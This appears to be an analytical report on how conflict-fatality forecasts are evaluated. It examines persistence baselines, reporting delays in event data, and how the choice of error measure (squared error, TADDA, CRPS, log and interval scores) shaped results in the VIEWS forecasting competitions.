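News reports are a stronger candidate than structural data because they change as quickly as conflicts do. Croicu and von der Maase started with 2.16 million news articles and kept about 274,000 on 25 heavily reported pairs of opponents, such as a government and a rebel group. They trained language models to predict whether the long-term trend in deaths from each pair's conflict would be rising, falling, flat or at zero. The test ran from January 2022 to March 2023. Their baseline was a distribution drawn from each pair's last twelve months of data.

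One month ahead, two versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, scored almost twice as high as the baseline on two classification measures. They were still better at three months but barely ahead at six. Mistral 7B, a much larger model, did worse than the baseline at every horizon, but it dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current language models.

The comparison may have been unequal. Croicu and von der Maase describe a baseline that drew on the last twelve months of the training period, which ended in December 2021. The language models used news from one month before each forecast period, so by March 2023 their information was more than a year newer than the baseline's. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from newer data rather than anything particular to news text. A rule that repeated each pair's latest trend would have been harder to beat, since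 a smoothed trend seldom changes direction from one month to the next.

The best case for using news to forecast conflict in countries that have been at peace comes from Mueller and Rauh (2021). In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, they used topics extracted from more than four million newspaper articles to predict the start of conflict. They found the forecasts useful even after weighing the cost of false alarms against the damage that prevention could avoid. Persistence predicts continued peace in all of these countries, so it cannot identify which ones are about to enter conflict.

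Chadefaux and Schincariol object that newspapers often report events after they happen, which makes it hard to tell whether an article predicts violence or describes it. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) notes that newspapers also concentrate on national events, which limits their use for local forecasts, and calls past conflict the most powerful predictor available. The evidence that structural data add little is therefore fairly strong for wars already under way. News looks more promising, but the evidence for it would be more convincing if the baseline had used counts as recent as the news.

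### Which version of the last count?

It is hard to give the forecast and the baseline the same information because the latest count is often incomplete. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's data for Africa every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and recorded when each event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events on 30 June and 870 in December.

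Suppose ACLED first recorded 435 events for the following week and eventually revised the count to 850 (both figures are invented). The error of a persistence forecast depends on which version of the data the evaluator uses, both for the count the forecast repeats and for the outcome.

| Count that persistence repeats | Forecast | Error against the first count (435) | Error against the final count (850) |
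|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 445 | 10 | 405 |
| First count, doubled to allow for late reports | 890 | 455 | 40 |
| Revised count | 870 | 435 | 20 |

An evaluator who tests persistence later with revised data will see a miss of only 20, but a forecaster who used it at the time would have missed by 405. Revised data make persistence look more accurate here because they include a count that did not exist when the forecast was made.

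The undercount can also make persistence too easy to beat. A model that doubled the latest count would have reduced the error from 405 to 40 without any information about the conflict. A fair baseline would make the same correction. Epidemiologists face the same problem with case counts and call such corrections nowcasting. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, by Johnson, Tang and colleagues, presents simple ways to do it. An undercount can also hide a change of direction. In an example from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020), revised data showed a rise that the surveillance system had missed at first.

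Reporting delays vary across Africa, so doubling every count would not work. Razakason and colleagues found longer delays in parts of Central and West Africa than in southern Africa. Events in Sudan tended to appear within the first five weeks, whereas relatively few did in Cameroon, where the chance that a missing event would appear peaked at around 13 weeks. Undercounting would therefore hurt persistence more in Cameroon than in Sudan. Protests, events with more deaths and events in democracies appeared sooner, so the first counts also distort the picture of what kind of violence is taking place.

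Revisions can also make persistence less accurate, as they probably did when UCDP raised Ethiopia's death toll for October 2022. Old events can also arrive in large batches. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan, all more than 40 weeks old. That was over twice the number it had recorded there for all of 2023. Razakason and colleagues removed this batch before modelling the delays.

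Chadefaux and Schincariol used a 2025 release of UCDP's data for tests that began in 2018, so their models had revised counts for the month before each forecast. Both main models had this advantage, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. But the test probably overstates how well past deaths would have predicted violence in real time, when a forecaster would have had only provisional counts. News reports might compare better then, because a forecaster can use them before the death counts are final.

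To compare a model and a baseline on equal information, an evaluator has to give both the data as they stood at the forecast origin, then score both against the same later version. epinowcast, which provides nowcasting software, recommends counting only reports that arrived within a fixed delay, because otherwise older dates have had longer to accumulate reports than recent ones. For weather forecasts, *HealDA* (2026) reports that changing only the dataset used for scoring can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, about as much as the differences researchers report between recent AI systems.

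Testing persistence on the data available at the time requires saved copies of that data. ACLED changes an event's timestamp whenever it edits the record, so Razakason and colleagues could not have used the current dataset to work out when each event first appeared. An evaluator without saved copies can still compare forecasts on revised data, but cannot tell how well persistence would have done at the time.

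## Error measures for single-number forecasts, and why predicting no change often wins

Even when a model and persistence use the same data, which one wins can depend on the error measure. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses. The mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count for far more. One miss of 100 deaths counts as much as 100 misses of one death under absolute error, and as much as 10,000 such misses under squared error.

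Suppose a forecaster believes that a country has a 90% chance of no deaths next month and a 10% chance of 100 deaths. The mean forecast is 10 deaths, and the median is zero.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 |
| 10 (the mean) | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 | 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900 |

Zero wins on absolute error and 10 wins on squared error, although both forecasts come from the same belief about the country.

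The same holds for any distribution. Raising a forecast by one death adds one to the absolute error if the outcome is at or below the original forecast, and subtracts one from it if the outcome is at least one death higher. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error only while a higher outcome is more likely than not, which stops being true at the median. The expected squared error of a forecast f is V + (m − f)², where m is the mean and V the variance of the outcome, so it is smallest when f = m.

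In a country at peace, persistence predicts zero, and zero is the median whenever the chance of any deaths is below 50%. No model can then have a lower expected absolute error than persistence, however well it estimates the risk. A model can do better on squared error, but not by much. If an outbreak of a given size has probability p, predicting the mean instead of zero reduces the expected squared error by the fraction p, which is 10% in the example and 1% in a country with a 1% risk.

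### The 2020–21 VIEWS competition

The choice of measure had a large effect in the first VIEWS competition. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, 15 teams submitted 17 sets of forecasts for Africa, nine for countries and eight for grid cells. The main task covered only October 2020 to March 2021, six months with few changes in violence, so the teams also forecast every month from January 2017 to December 2019 at the same horizons of two to seven months.

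The entries used very different data and methods. Mueller and Rauh used their newspaper topics, Oswald and Ohrenhofer counted views of Wikipedia pages, and Hultman, Leis and Nilsson used the locations of UN peacekeepers. Chadefaux looked for past sequences of violence that resembled the latest one in shape. Other teams used neural networks or Markov models, which estimate the chances of moving between states such as peace and war.

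All of them had to predict the change in ln(deaths + 1), and this scale pulls forecasts of rare, large events towards zero. In the example above, the mean of ln(deaths + 1) is 0.46, which corresponds to 0.6 deaths instead of 10. The best forecast under squared error would have been 0.1 deaths if the organisers had added 0.1 instead of 1 before taking logarithms, and 2.7 if they had added 10. Hegre and colleagues called the choice of 1 arbitrary and used plain counts in the second competition. They expected plain counts to reward models that predicted slightly more than zero. This is true for squared error but not for absolute error, because the median in the example is zero on either scale.

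The organisers announced squared error as the main measure, and many teams designed their models to minimise it. A second, new measure, targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation (TADDA), adds a penalty to the absolute error when a forecast gets the direction of change wrong. The penalty applies only if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048, or roughly a 5% change in deaths in either direction. The penalty equals the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band.

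Suppose a model predicts a change of 0.5 and the actual change is −0.7. The absolute error is 1.2 and the penalty for predicting the wrong direction is 0.452, so the TADDA score is 1.652. The no-change forecast scores 0.7 and never gets a penalty, because it doesn't predict a direction.

On TADDA, the no-change forecast beat every country-level entry, but at the grid level, D'Orazio and Lin's model and Fritz and colleagues' model beat it for October 2020. The competition's independent scoring committee objected that TADDA would favour models that predicted almost no change, and based its accuracy award on squared error alone.

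### Which forecast does TADDA reward?

In *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) worked out which number a forecaster should report to get the best expected TADDA score. If neither a rise nor a fall beyond the band is more than 50% likely, the best choice is the median, which lies inside the band. If a rise beyond the band is more than 50% likely, the best choice may still be only 0.048, the edge of the band.

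For example, suppose a forecaster sees a 55% chance of a rise, a 25% chance of a fall and a 20% chance of no change. A forecast above 0.048 is worth the risk of a penalty only if the chance of a rise exceeds half of 1 plus the chance of a fall, which here is 62.5%. The forecaster should therefore predict a rise of about 5%, even if any rise is likely to be tenfold.

Bracher and colleagues also calculated expected scores for an invented, skewed distribution of changes. Predicting its mean, 0.167, gave an expected TADDA score of 0.219, compared with 0.216 for predicting no change. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported the mean, which minimises expected squared error, would therefore be expected to score worse than one who always predicted no change. Most entries had aimed to minimise squared error, which may explain why so many lost to the no-change forecast.

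To test this explanation, Bracher and colleagues returned to the competition's country data for 2017–2019. They treated each country's last nine monthly counts as equally likely outcomes and derived two forecasts from them, one for each measure. The table compares these with the no-change forecast, an ensemble (a weighted average of the teams' country forecasts), and the ViEWS "benchmark model". The benchmark model was a random forest with more than 400 variables, not the no-change forecast.

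| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS random forest | 0.747 | 0.527 |
| Ensemble of the entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Last nine months, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Last nine months, adapted to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The ensemble's squared error was 30% lower than that of the no-change forecast, but its TADDA score was 3% higher. The nine-month forecast adapted to TADDA beat the no-change forecast on that measure at every horizon from two to seven months, although the committee had written that no model could. It did so mostly by predicting exactly zero change, which it did in 79% of cases, while the actual change was zero in 72%.

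As a group, the entries beat persistence on squared error, but most of the ensemble's advantage did not require news, Wikipedia or peacekeeping data. A plain average of the last nine months, taken on the log scale, reduced the error by 28%. It was more accurate than the ensemble at horizons of two to four months (0.487 against 0.504 at two months) and less accurate from five months onwards. The organisers had also set the ensemble's weights using the entries' squared errors for 2017–2019, the same years as in the table, which probably improved its score slightly.

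### Did no change beat most of the models?

For countries, the no-change forecast beat most of the competition's models on TADDA but apparently not on squared error, although Hegre and colleagues state that it beat most of them on common error measures. The ViEWS random forest had a lower squared error than the no-change forecast, and almost all the entries beat the random forest on most measures. Any entry that beat the random forest on squared error would also have beaten the no-change forecast.

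The statement fits the grid better, since predicting zero change there had a lower squared error than many of the entries. *Predicting (de-)escalation of sub-national violence using gradient boosting* (Vestby, Brandsch and colleagues, 2022) describes one entry, and 99.56% of the monthly changes in the data used for it were zero. A forecast of zero change in every cell had a squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.047 for the ViEWS random forest. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* gives 0.049 for the random forest.

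The random forest may have lost on the grid because the changes it predicted were too large. The organisers had rescaled its forecasts to vary about as much as the actual changes. Such forecasts have a squared error of 2V(1 − r), as persistence does in a stationary series, where V is here the variance of the actual changes and r is the forecasts' correlation with them. The no-change forecast has an error of V, so the rescaled forecasts could beat it only if r was above 0.5.

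If the rescaling worked as intended, errors of 0.032 and 0.047 imply a correlation of about 0.27. Multiplying every forecast by 0.27 would then have reduced the random forest's error to about 0.030, slightly better than predicting no change. The forecasts seem to have contained some information about where violence would change, but they were so large that they added more error than this information removed. Vestby and colleagues found that their own model, too, tended to score better on squared error when they multiplied its predictions by 0.25.

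### Concordance correlation

Vestby and colleagues instead concluded from these results that squared error was the wrong measure for the grid, because a forecast of zero change everywhere is useless as a warning. Their main entry used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and gives more weight to cases that the earlier trees predicted badly. They chose it over their random forest, which had a lower squared error, because the boosted model responded more to signs of change.

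They proposed judging such models by the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989 to check how well two sets of measurements agree. For forecasts f and outcomes y, it is

2 × cov(f, y) / [var(f) + var(y) + (mean of f − mean of y)²].

The concordance correlation is 1 if every forecast equals its outcome. An ordinary correlation can also be 1 when every forecast is double its outcome, but the concordance correlation is then lower. Predicting no change always scores zero, because a constant forecast has no covariance with the outcomes.

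*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* objects that the concordance coefficient can penalise a more accurate model for being cautious. Suppose a model's forecasts correlate at 0.4 with the outcomes and are scaled to minimise squared error. Their squared error is 0.84V, compared with V for the no-change forecast, and their concordance is 0.28. If the modeller multiplies every forecast by 2.5, which adds no information, concordance rises to 0.40 but squared error rises to 1.20V, which is worse than predicting no change.

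Vestby and colleagues found something similar. With data on the previous month's deaths, the gradient boosting model had a concordance of about 0.4, but its squared error was about 80% higher than that of predicting no change. Without data on recent deaths, its concordance was close to zero.

Even the score of 0.4 may overstate how well the model predicted violence. In 43% of the cell-months with deaths, the same cell had none in the month before or the month after. If a cell's deaths run 0, 5, 0, the changes on the log scale are 1.79 and −1.79. A model that knows about the five deaths can predict the fall simply because most cells have no deaths in most months. Vestby and colleagues acknowledged this problem and thought their model was mainly predicting such falls.

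The all-zero forecast would predict those falls too, because predicting no deaths anywhere means predicting a fall to zero wherever there has just been violence. If a cell's deaths in one month had no correlation with its deaths in the next, this forecast's concordance, measured on changes, would be about 0.67. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.5. Concordance correlation removes the advantage of predicting no change, but an evaluator using it would also need the all-zero forecast as a baseline.

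### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Vestby and colleagues repeat the statistician Tilmann Gneiting's warning that evaluating single-number forecasts can turn into data-mining unless the evaluator chooses the measure beforehand. The warning applies to their own proposal, because they argued for a different measure after their preferred model had done badly on the one the organisers had announced. They also compared ten models on five measures, and with so many combinations, some model is likely to look good on some measure by chance.

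Their argument about zeros, however, does not depend on the results. Anyone who knew that more than 99% of the outcomes would be zero could have predicted that always forecasting zero would give a low squared error. This is a good reason to consider another measure, but not to accept a ranking based on a measure chosen after the results were known. A new competition that announced concordance correlation in advance would test that measure more fairly.

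The scoring committee also rejected TADDA after seeing that the no-change forecast came first, though it returned to a measure the teams had known about from the start. The organisers later introduced TADDA2, a version that adds a penalty for predicting no change when violence does change, and said it would have suited the competition better. They may be right, but the teams had not designed their forecasts for it.

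Bracher and colleagues recommend that organisers announce either the exact measure or the quantity that forecasters should report, such as the mean or the median. The evaluation of the 2020–21 competition used 13 measures, and a team that submits one number per country cannot optimise it for all of them. Several measures can give a fuller picture, but Bracher and colleagues argue that they should all reward the same quantity. Otherwise, a team may rank low only because it reported a mean when the evaluator wanted a median.

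The organisers can avoid choosing between the mean and the median by asking for a whole probability distribution, as VIEWS did in its second competition. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. Hegre and colleagues use the same example but with one death in the second case, and they give its mean as 1.2 when it is 0.6.

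### The same split on social media

Outside conflict forecasting, whether naive baselines or trained models do better also depends on the error measure. For *SURGE*, Su, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected about 817,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Threads on 67 public events, including earthquakes, elections and the Super Bowl. They used the previous fourteen days to forecast the number of posts and their average sentiment over the next seven, at daily, 12-hour and six-hour intervals. One naive baseline repeated the last value, and the other averaged the last seven values. They compared these with eight trained models, including one that used GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

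The table gives the lowest error in each group, measured in units of each series' standard deviation (squared for squared error).

| Series | Absolute error, naive | Absolute error, trained | Squared error, naive | Squared error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, daily | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| Posts, 12-hour | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| Posts, 6-hour | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
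| Sentiment, daily | 0.465 | 0.497 | 0.987 | 0.849 |
| Sentiment, 12-hour | 0.403 | 0.428 | 1.055 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment, 6-hour | 0.373 | 0.398 | 0.944 | 0.859 |

A naive baseline had the lowest absolute error in four of the six tests, and a trained model had the lowest squared error in all six. Picking the best model after the test favors the trained group, because it has eight models and there are only two naive baselines. But for daily posts, all eight trained models had lower squared errors than either baseline, so this advantage cannot explain that result.

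Su and colleagues suggest that the trained models' smoother, more cautious predictions avoid some extreme misses but produce larger errors at ordinary times. They had trained these models to minimise squared error, which partly explains why the models did worse on absolute error. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Two of the models generated many possible futures and reported the median, which is the right choice for absolute error if the distribution is accurate. Both still had higher absolute errors than the best naive baseline in every test.

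Su and colleagues' treatment of silent periods may also have improved persistence's scores. When nobody posted during a period, they filled the gap with the last earlier value, even for the number of posts. If a silence began just after the forecast origin, persistence was scored as exactly right until people started posting again, although the true number of posts was zero. Such gaps are probably common for smaller events. The 901 posts about the 2024 Cannes Film Festival, for example, cover 575 six-hour periods, an average of fewer than two posts per period. Su and colleagues could test how much of persistence's lead is real by scoring silent periods as zero posts and retraining the models to minimise absolute error.

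## Scoring forecasts that give a whole distribution

In a country at peace, no single number can have a lower expected absolute error than persistence, but a forecast that gives a whole distribution can score better. A forecaster who sees a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100 can report both probabilities instead of choosing between the median of zero and the mean of 10. PRIO argues that policymakers could act earlier if they knew about a small chance of 1,000 deaths next month as well as the likely figure of about 10.

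Evaluators need a way to compare a forecast distribution with a single outcome. For its second competition, VIEWS chose the CRPS as its main score and added a log score and an interval score. Lower is better on all three, but a forecast can beat persistence on one score and not on another, and the size of the improvement can also depend on the score.

### How the CRPS works

Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to x deaths or fewer, and let y be the number of people who die. The score is

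CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In the example, F(x) is 0.9 for every x from 0 up to 100. If nobody dies, the forecast is off by 0.1 over that whole stretch, and the score is 100 × 0.1² = 1. If 100 people die, it is off by 0.9, and the score is 100 × 0.9² = 81. When the forecaster is right about the risk, the expected CRPS is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. A flat forecast of zero scores either 0 or 100, which averages 10.

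A forecast that gives probability q to 100 deaths has an expected score of 9 + 100(q − 0.1)², so the forecaster cannot improve on 9 by overstating or understating the risk. Claiming a 20% risk scores 10 on average, the same as claiming no risk, and claiming 50% scores 25.

When the true risk is 1%, forecasting it exactly instead of predicting zero lowers the expected score by only 1%, as with squared error. A model could therefore estimate the risk correctly in every peaceful country and still barely beat persistence there.

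### Why propriety matters

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The CRPS is proper, but a score that credits each forecast with the probability it gave to what happened is not. In the example, the honest forecaster would earn 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise, an average of 0.82. The flat forecast of zero would average 0.9, so this score would push every team towards predicting no deaths. Hegre and colleagues mention it as an option for future work, but it would be very badly suited to data that are mostly zeros.

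A proper score favors the true distribution on average, but in a short test a single bad month can give a better score to a forecast that overstates the risk. Hegre and colleagues illustrate the CRPS with two forecasts. The first gives 90% to no deaths and 10% to 101, and the second gives 50% to no deaths and 50% to 120. They score both on two months, one with no deaths and one with 101. The second forecast wins, averaging 30 against 41.41 for the first (lower is better). But if 101 deaths occur in one month in ten and none in the others, the first forecast has an expected score of 9.09 and the second still has 30.

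### The log score and the interval score

The log score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 50% scores 1, 25% scores 2, and zero gets an infinite penalty. VIEWS collected each forecast as a sample of possible death counts, which can easily miss the exact number. It therefore sorted the counts into 11 ranges, from exactly zero to more than 1,000, and added one imaginary count to each range. If n of 1,000 sampled counts fall in the right range, the score is −log₂[(n + 1)/1,011], which cannot exceed 9.98.

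The imaginary draws make the score very slightly improper. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 1% would do best to submit nine violent draws out of 1,000 instead of ten. The boundaries of the ranges matter more. If 101 people die, a forecast of exactly 100 gets the worst possible score and a forecast of 250 gets an almost perfect one, because 101 and 250 share a range. Above 1,000 deaths, the score does not depend on the size of the miss. The CRPS, by contrast, always gives a worse score to a forecast far from the outcome than to one close to it.

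The interval score uses only the two ends of a range, L and U. VIEWS used the central 90% of each forecast distribution, for which the score is

(U − L) + 20 × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

The 20 is 2/α, where α is 0.1, the probability left outside the range. A narrow range scores well if it contains the outcome, but a forecaster who makes it too narrow gets a large penalty for each miss.

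The three scores differ greatly for the same small risk. The table gives expected scores for a place where the risk of 100 deaths is first 10% and then 1%.

| Score | 10% risk, true distribution | 10% risk, flat zero | 1% risk, true distribution | 1% risk, flat zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 9 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| VIEWS log score | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.094 | 0.114 |
| 90% interval score | 100 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

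Knowing about a 1% risk improves the log score by about 18% and the CRPS by 1%. It does not improve the interval score, because the range ends at the 95th percentile, which is still zero. On the VIEWS grid, where about 99% of cell-months have no deaths, the interval score therefore cannot distinguish a good estimate of a low risk from a forecast of zero deaths. For the all-zero forecast, the interval score is 20 times the CRPS.

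None of these scores rewards a forecast for being close to the right place or month. If a model predicts 10 deaths in one cell and they occur in a neighboring cell, it is off by 10 in both cells, for a total CRPS of 20, while the all-zero forecast scores 10. In the July 2024 preprint about the competition, Hegre and colleagues listed such "nearness" among the qualities they wanted to reward, because a forecast 100 km off is better than one 1,000 km off. They left it out of the list in the published article.

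### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually submit a set of percentiles instead of a sample, and they score them with the weighted interval score. It combines the absolute error of the median, m, with the interval scores of K ranges:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where αₖ is the probability outside range k and ISₖ is that range's interval score. Take a forecast with a median of 40 cases, a 50% range from 30 to 60 and a 90% range from 10 to 100. If 120 cases occur, the median contributes half of 80, or 40. The 50% range has an interval score of 30 + 4 × 60 = 270, which contributes 67.5, and the 90% range has 90 + 20 × 20 = 490, which contributes 24.5. The total of 132, divided by 2.5, gives a score of 52.8. The median alone would have scored 80.

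The weighted interval score comes close to the CRPS when it uses many ranges, and it is proper for the percentiles the forecaster must report. Like the CRPS, it depends on scale, so a 10% error in California counts for far more than a 10% error in Vermont.

### Giving persistence a spread

A persistence forecast is a single number, so an evaluator has to either treat it as certain or choose a spread to put around it. That choice can affect the comparison as much as anything in the model being tested.

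The Poisson spread that VIEWS used is far too narrow for a large war. After a month with 400 deaths, its 90% range runs from about 367 to 433, but a war's monthly toll often changes by a hundred or more. The range is also the same whether the forecast is three or fourteen months ahead. VIEWS applied the same spread to any team that submitted only single numbers, though according to the preprint it probably understates the uncertainty.

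Suppose a country's monthly deaths over the past year were 150, 220, 180, 300, 260, 350, 240, 310, 420, 330, 280 and 400. One alternative is centred on 400 and adds and subtracts each of the eleven past monthly changes. Another, the recent-history distribution, uses the twelve counts. The table gives the CRPS of each for three possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Range | 400 die | 250 die | Nobody dies |
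|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson around 400 | 367 to 433 (90%) | 5 | 139 | 389 |
| 400 plus or minus past changes | 280 to 520 | 33 | 100 | 350 |
| Last twelve months | 150 to 420 | 72 | 27 | 242 |

Both versions are centred on 400, and the Poisson version scores better only if the toll hardly changes. If the next change is as large as a typical past one, and equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the Poisson version has an expected CRPS of about 71.5, against 49.6 for the version based on past changes. A model could therefore beat VIEWS's persistence forecast by 31% in this country just by using a wider distribution, with no information about whether the toll would rise or fall.

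A baseline built from past changes removes this easy gain, so beating it is better evidence that a model can predict direction. The recent-history distribution moves the centre of the forecast as well as the spread. Here its average is 287 deaths, which improves its score if the violence subsides and worsens it if deaths continue at 400. In a country with no deaths all year, the choice of baseline makes no difference, since all three methods give zero deaths a probability of 100%.

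The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups, also centred its baseline on the latest count and based the spread on past changes in both directions. The baseline's four-week forecast added four random draws from those changes, which made its range roughly twice as wide as that of the one-week forecast.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues compared 27 models with this baseline on weekly deaths, and two-thirds of the models were more accurate. Flu models did about as well against FluSight's baseline in the winter of 2022–23, but much worse the winter before. These baselines were harder to beat than a Poisson spread would have been, because they already allowed for the usual size of weekly swings.

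### The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge

In April 2023, VIEWS invited entries for its second competition, with funding from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. Nine teams forecast deaths by country worldwide, six forecast them by grid cell in Africa and the Middle East, and two of the teams did both. For each place and month, a team could submit between 15 and 1,000 possible death counts drawn from its forecast distribution.

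The teams forecast the six test years from 2018 to 2023 and the live period from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers planned to give the two periods about equal weight, since one year of deaths is weak evidence of a model's usual performance.

Only the live forecasts were blind, because the teams submitted their final versions in June 2024, when the outcomes for 2018 to 2023 were already public. One entry, by Bodentien and Rüter, fitted a negative binomial distribution to each country's past deaths. According to the preprint, they chose how many past months to use by minimising the CRPS in the test set. If the test set means the six years from 2018 to 2023, their scores for those years are too good. The live period had a different weakness, because VIEWS planned to score those forecasts against UCDP's provisional counts instead of the final ones.

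Many teams tried to model the zeros separately from the scale of the violence. Fritz, Dworschak and Mehrl first estimated whether anyone would die in a country, then whether anyone would die in a particular cell, and then how many would die. Gleditsch, Klebe and Metternich grouped pairs of armed opponents by how their fighting had developed. The Conflict Forecast team used topics from more than six million newspaper articles. Muchlinski and Thornhill supplied no spread for the test years, so the organisers gave their forecasts the Poisson spread, which probably worsened their CRPS.

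### A transformer that won on one score and lost on another

The University of Turin's entry scored better than the recent-history distribution on the CRPS but much worse on the log score. *Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers* (Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) trained on each country's past deaths and other data. It outputs a negative binomial distribution for each month. The table compares it with the twelve-month history over the six test years.

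| Year | CRPS, transformer | CRPS, recent history | Log score, transformer | Log score, recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12.17 | 14.48 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 10.45 | 9.15 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 2020 | 23.76 | 21.34 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 2021 | 76.88 | 76.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2022 | 119.05 | 124.00 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| 2023 | 51.11 | 50.36 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Average | 48.90 | 49.36 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

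Macis and colleagues give the benchmark's average CRPS as 49.03, but their yearly scores average 49.36, the figure that Hegre and colleagues report. The transformer's lead is therefore 0.9%, slightly larger than Macis and colleagues claimed, but still weak evidence that it forecasts better. The transformer beat the benchmark in only two of the six years, and without 2022 its average would have been worse, at 34.88 against the benchmark's 34.43. In 2022 the benchmark did so badly that predicting no deaths anywhere also beat it.

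The transformer lost on the log score every year, even though Macis and colleagues trained it to minimise a log score, one without VIEWS's ranges. It may have put a little too much probability on deaths in peaceful countries. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of one death to a country where nobody dies. Its CRPS there is only 0.04, but its VIEWS log score is 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a forecast that gives all its probability to zero. Judging by the all-zero forecast's log score, nobody died in about 84% of the country-months. An error of this size in all of them would account for most of the gap between 0.96 and 0.65, but would add only about 0.03 to the average CRPS.

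The right score depends on the user. A false 20% chance of one death matters little to an agency that plans for the number of casualties. But for an agency that wants to know which countries will stay peaceful, the model's forecast is worse than one based on a year of past counts. Macis and colleagues had not yet tuned the model, so a later version might do better on both scores.

### Decision trees on the grid

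The most consistent gains over simple benchmarks came from forecasts for individual grid cells. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) used one set of decision trees to estimate the probability of any deaths in a cell and another, trained only on cell-months with deaths, to estimate how many. If the first set gave a 5% risk, they filled 5% of the forecast's 1,000 draws with counts from the second set and the rest with zeros. They built a separate model for each horizon from three to fourteen months and tuned the models on data that ended in October 2017, before the first test year.

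The table compares the CRPS of their main model with the best of the five VIEWS benchmarks in each year.

| Year | Decision trees | Best benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 3.9% |

Beating the best of five benchmarks every year is a hard test, since nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best. Much of this success doesn't show in the six-year average, because a few extreme death tolls made the scores for 2021 and 2022 so large that these two years supply 78% of the model's total. In both years, every benchmark except persistence scored within 2% of the model. Over all six years, the model's average score is only 2.6% better than that of the benchmark based on each cell and its neighbours.

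To test whether such small differences matter in practice, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts that put the right number of deaths in the right cells, then moved some of the predicted deaths to randomly chosen cells. Misplacing another 10% of violent cell-months raised the CRPS by 0.018 when the share of violent cells matched 2018, and by 0.027 when it matched 2023. The model's average lead of 0.007 over the best benchmark is therefore equivalent to finding about another 3% or 4% of the violent cell-months. The simulation does not show how large a lead could arise by chance.

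Mittermaier and colleagues' log scores make the lead over the twelve-month history look much larger than it is. They report about 0.86 for that benchmark in every year, whereas Hegre and colleagues report 0.08 to 0.10. The difference probably arose because VIEWS expanded the benchmark's twelve draws to 1,000 before scoring and Mittermaier and colleagues did not. With only twelve draws, the 11 imaginary draws make up almost half of the total, so even a correct forecast of no deaths scores 0.82. The trees still beat the published figures, at 0.077 against 0.09.

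The model was better at identifying dangerous places than at timing the violence. Near a war, it often gave neighbouring cells similar distributions, though only some of them then had deaths. It also left some chance of violence everywhere, which slightly worsens its score in cells that stay quiet. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its draws were zero, but many people died.

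### The live forecasts

The benchmark using the twelve-month recent-history distribution led both rankings in February 2025, when at most eight months of outcomes were available. PRIO reported that two entries followed it closely in the country ranking. One was Patrick Brandt's Bayesian regression model, which used a negative binomial distribution. The other was the Markov model from Randahl and Vegelius's *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). It sorts countries into states of conflict, simulates their monthly moves between those states, and draws a death toll to match each state. In the grid ranking, the decision trees came right after the benchmark.

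The benchmark's lead is stronger evidence than its record in the test years, because nobody knew the outcomes behind that lead in advance. VIEWS added this benchmark late, but that does little to excuse the entrants it beat. Anyone with the past year's counts could have produced the same forecast, and Drauz and Becker came close to doing so.

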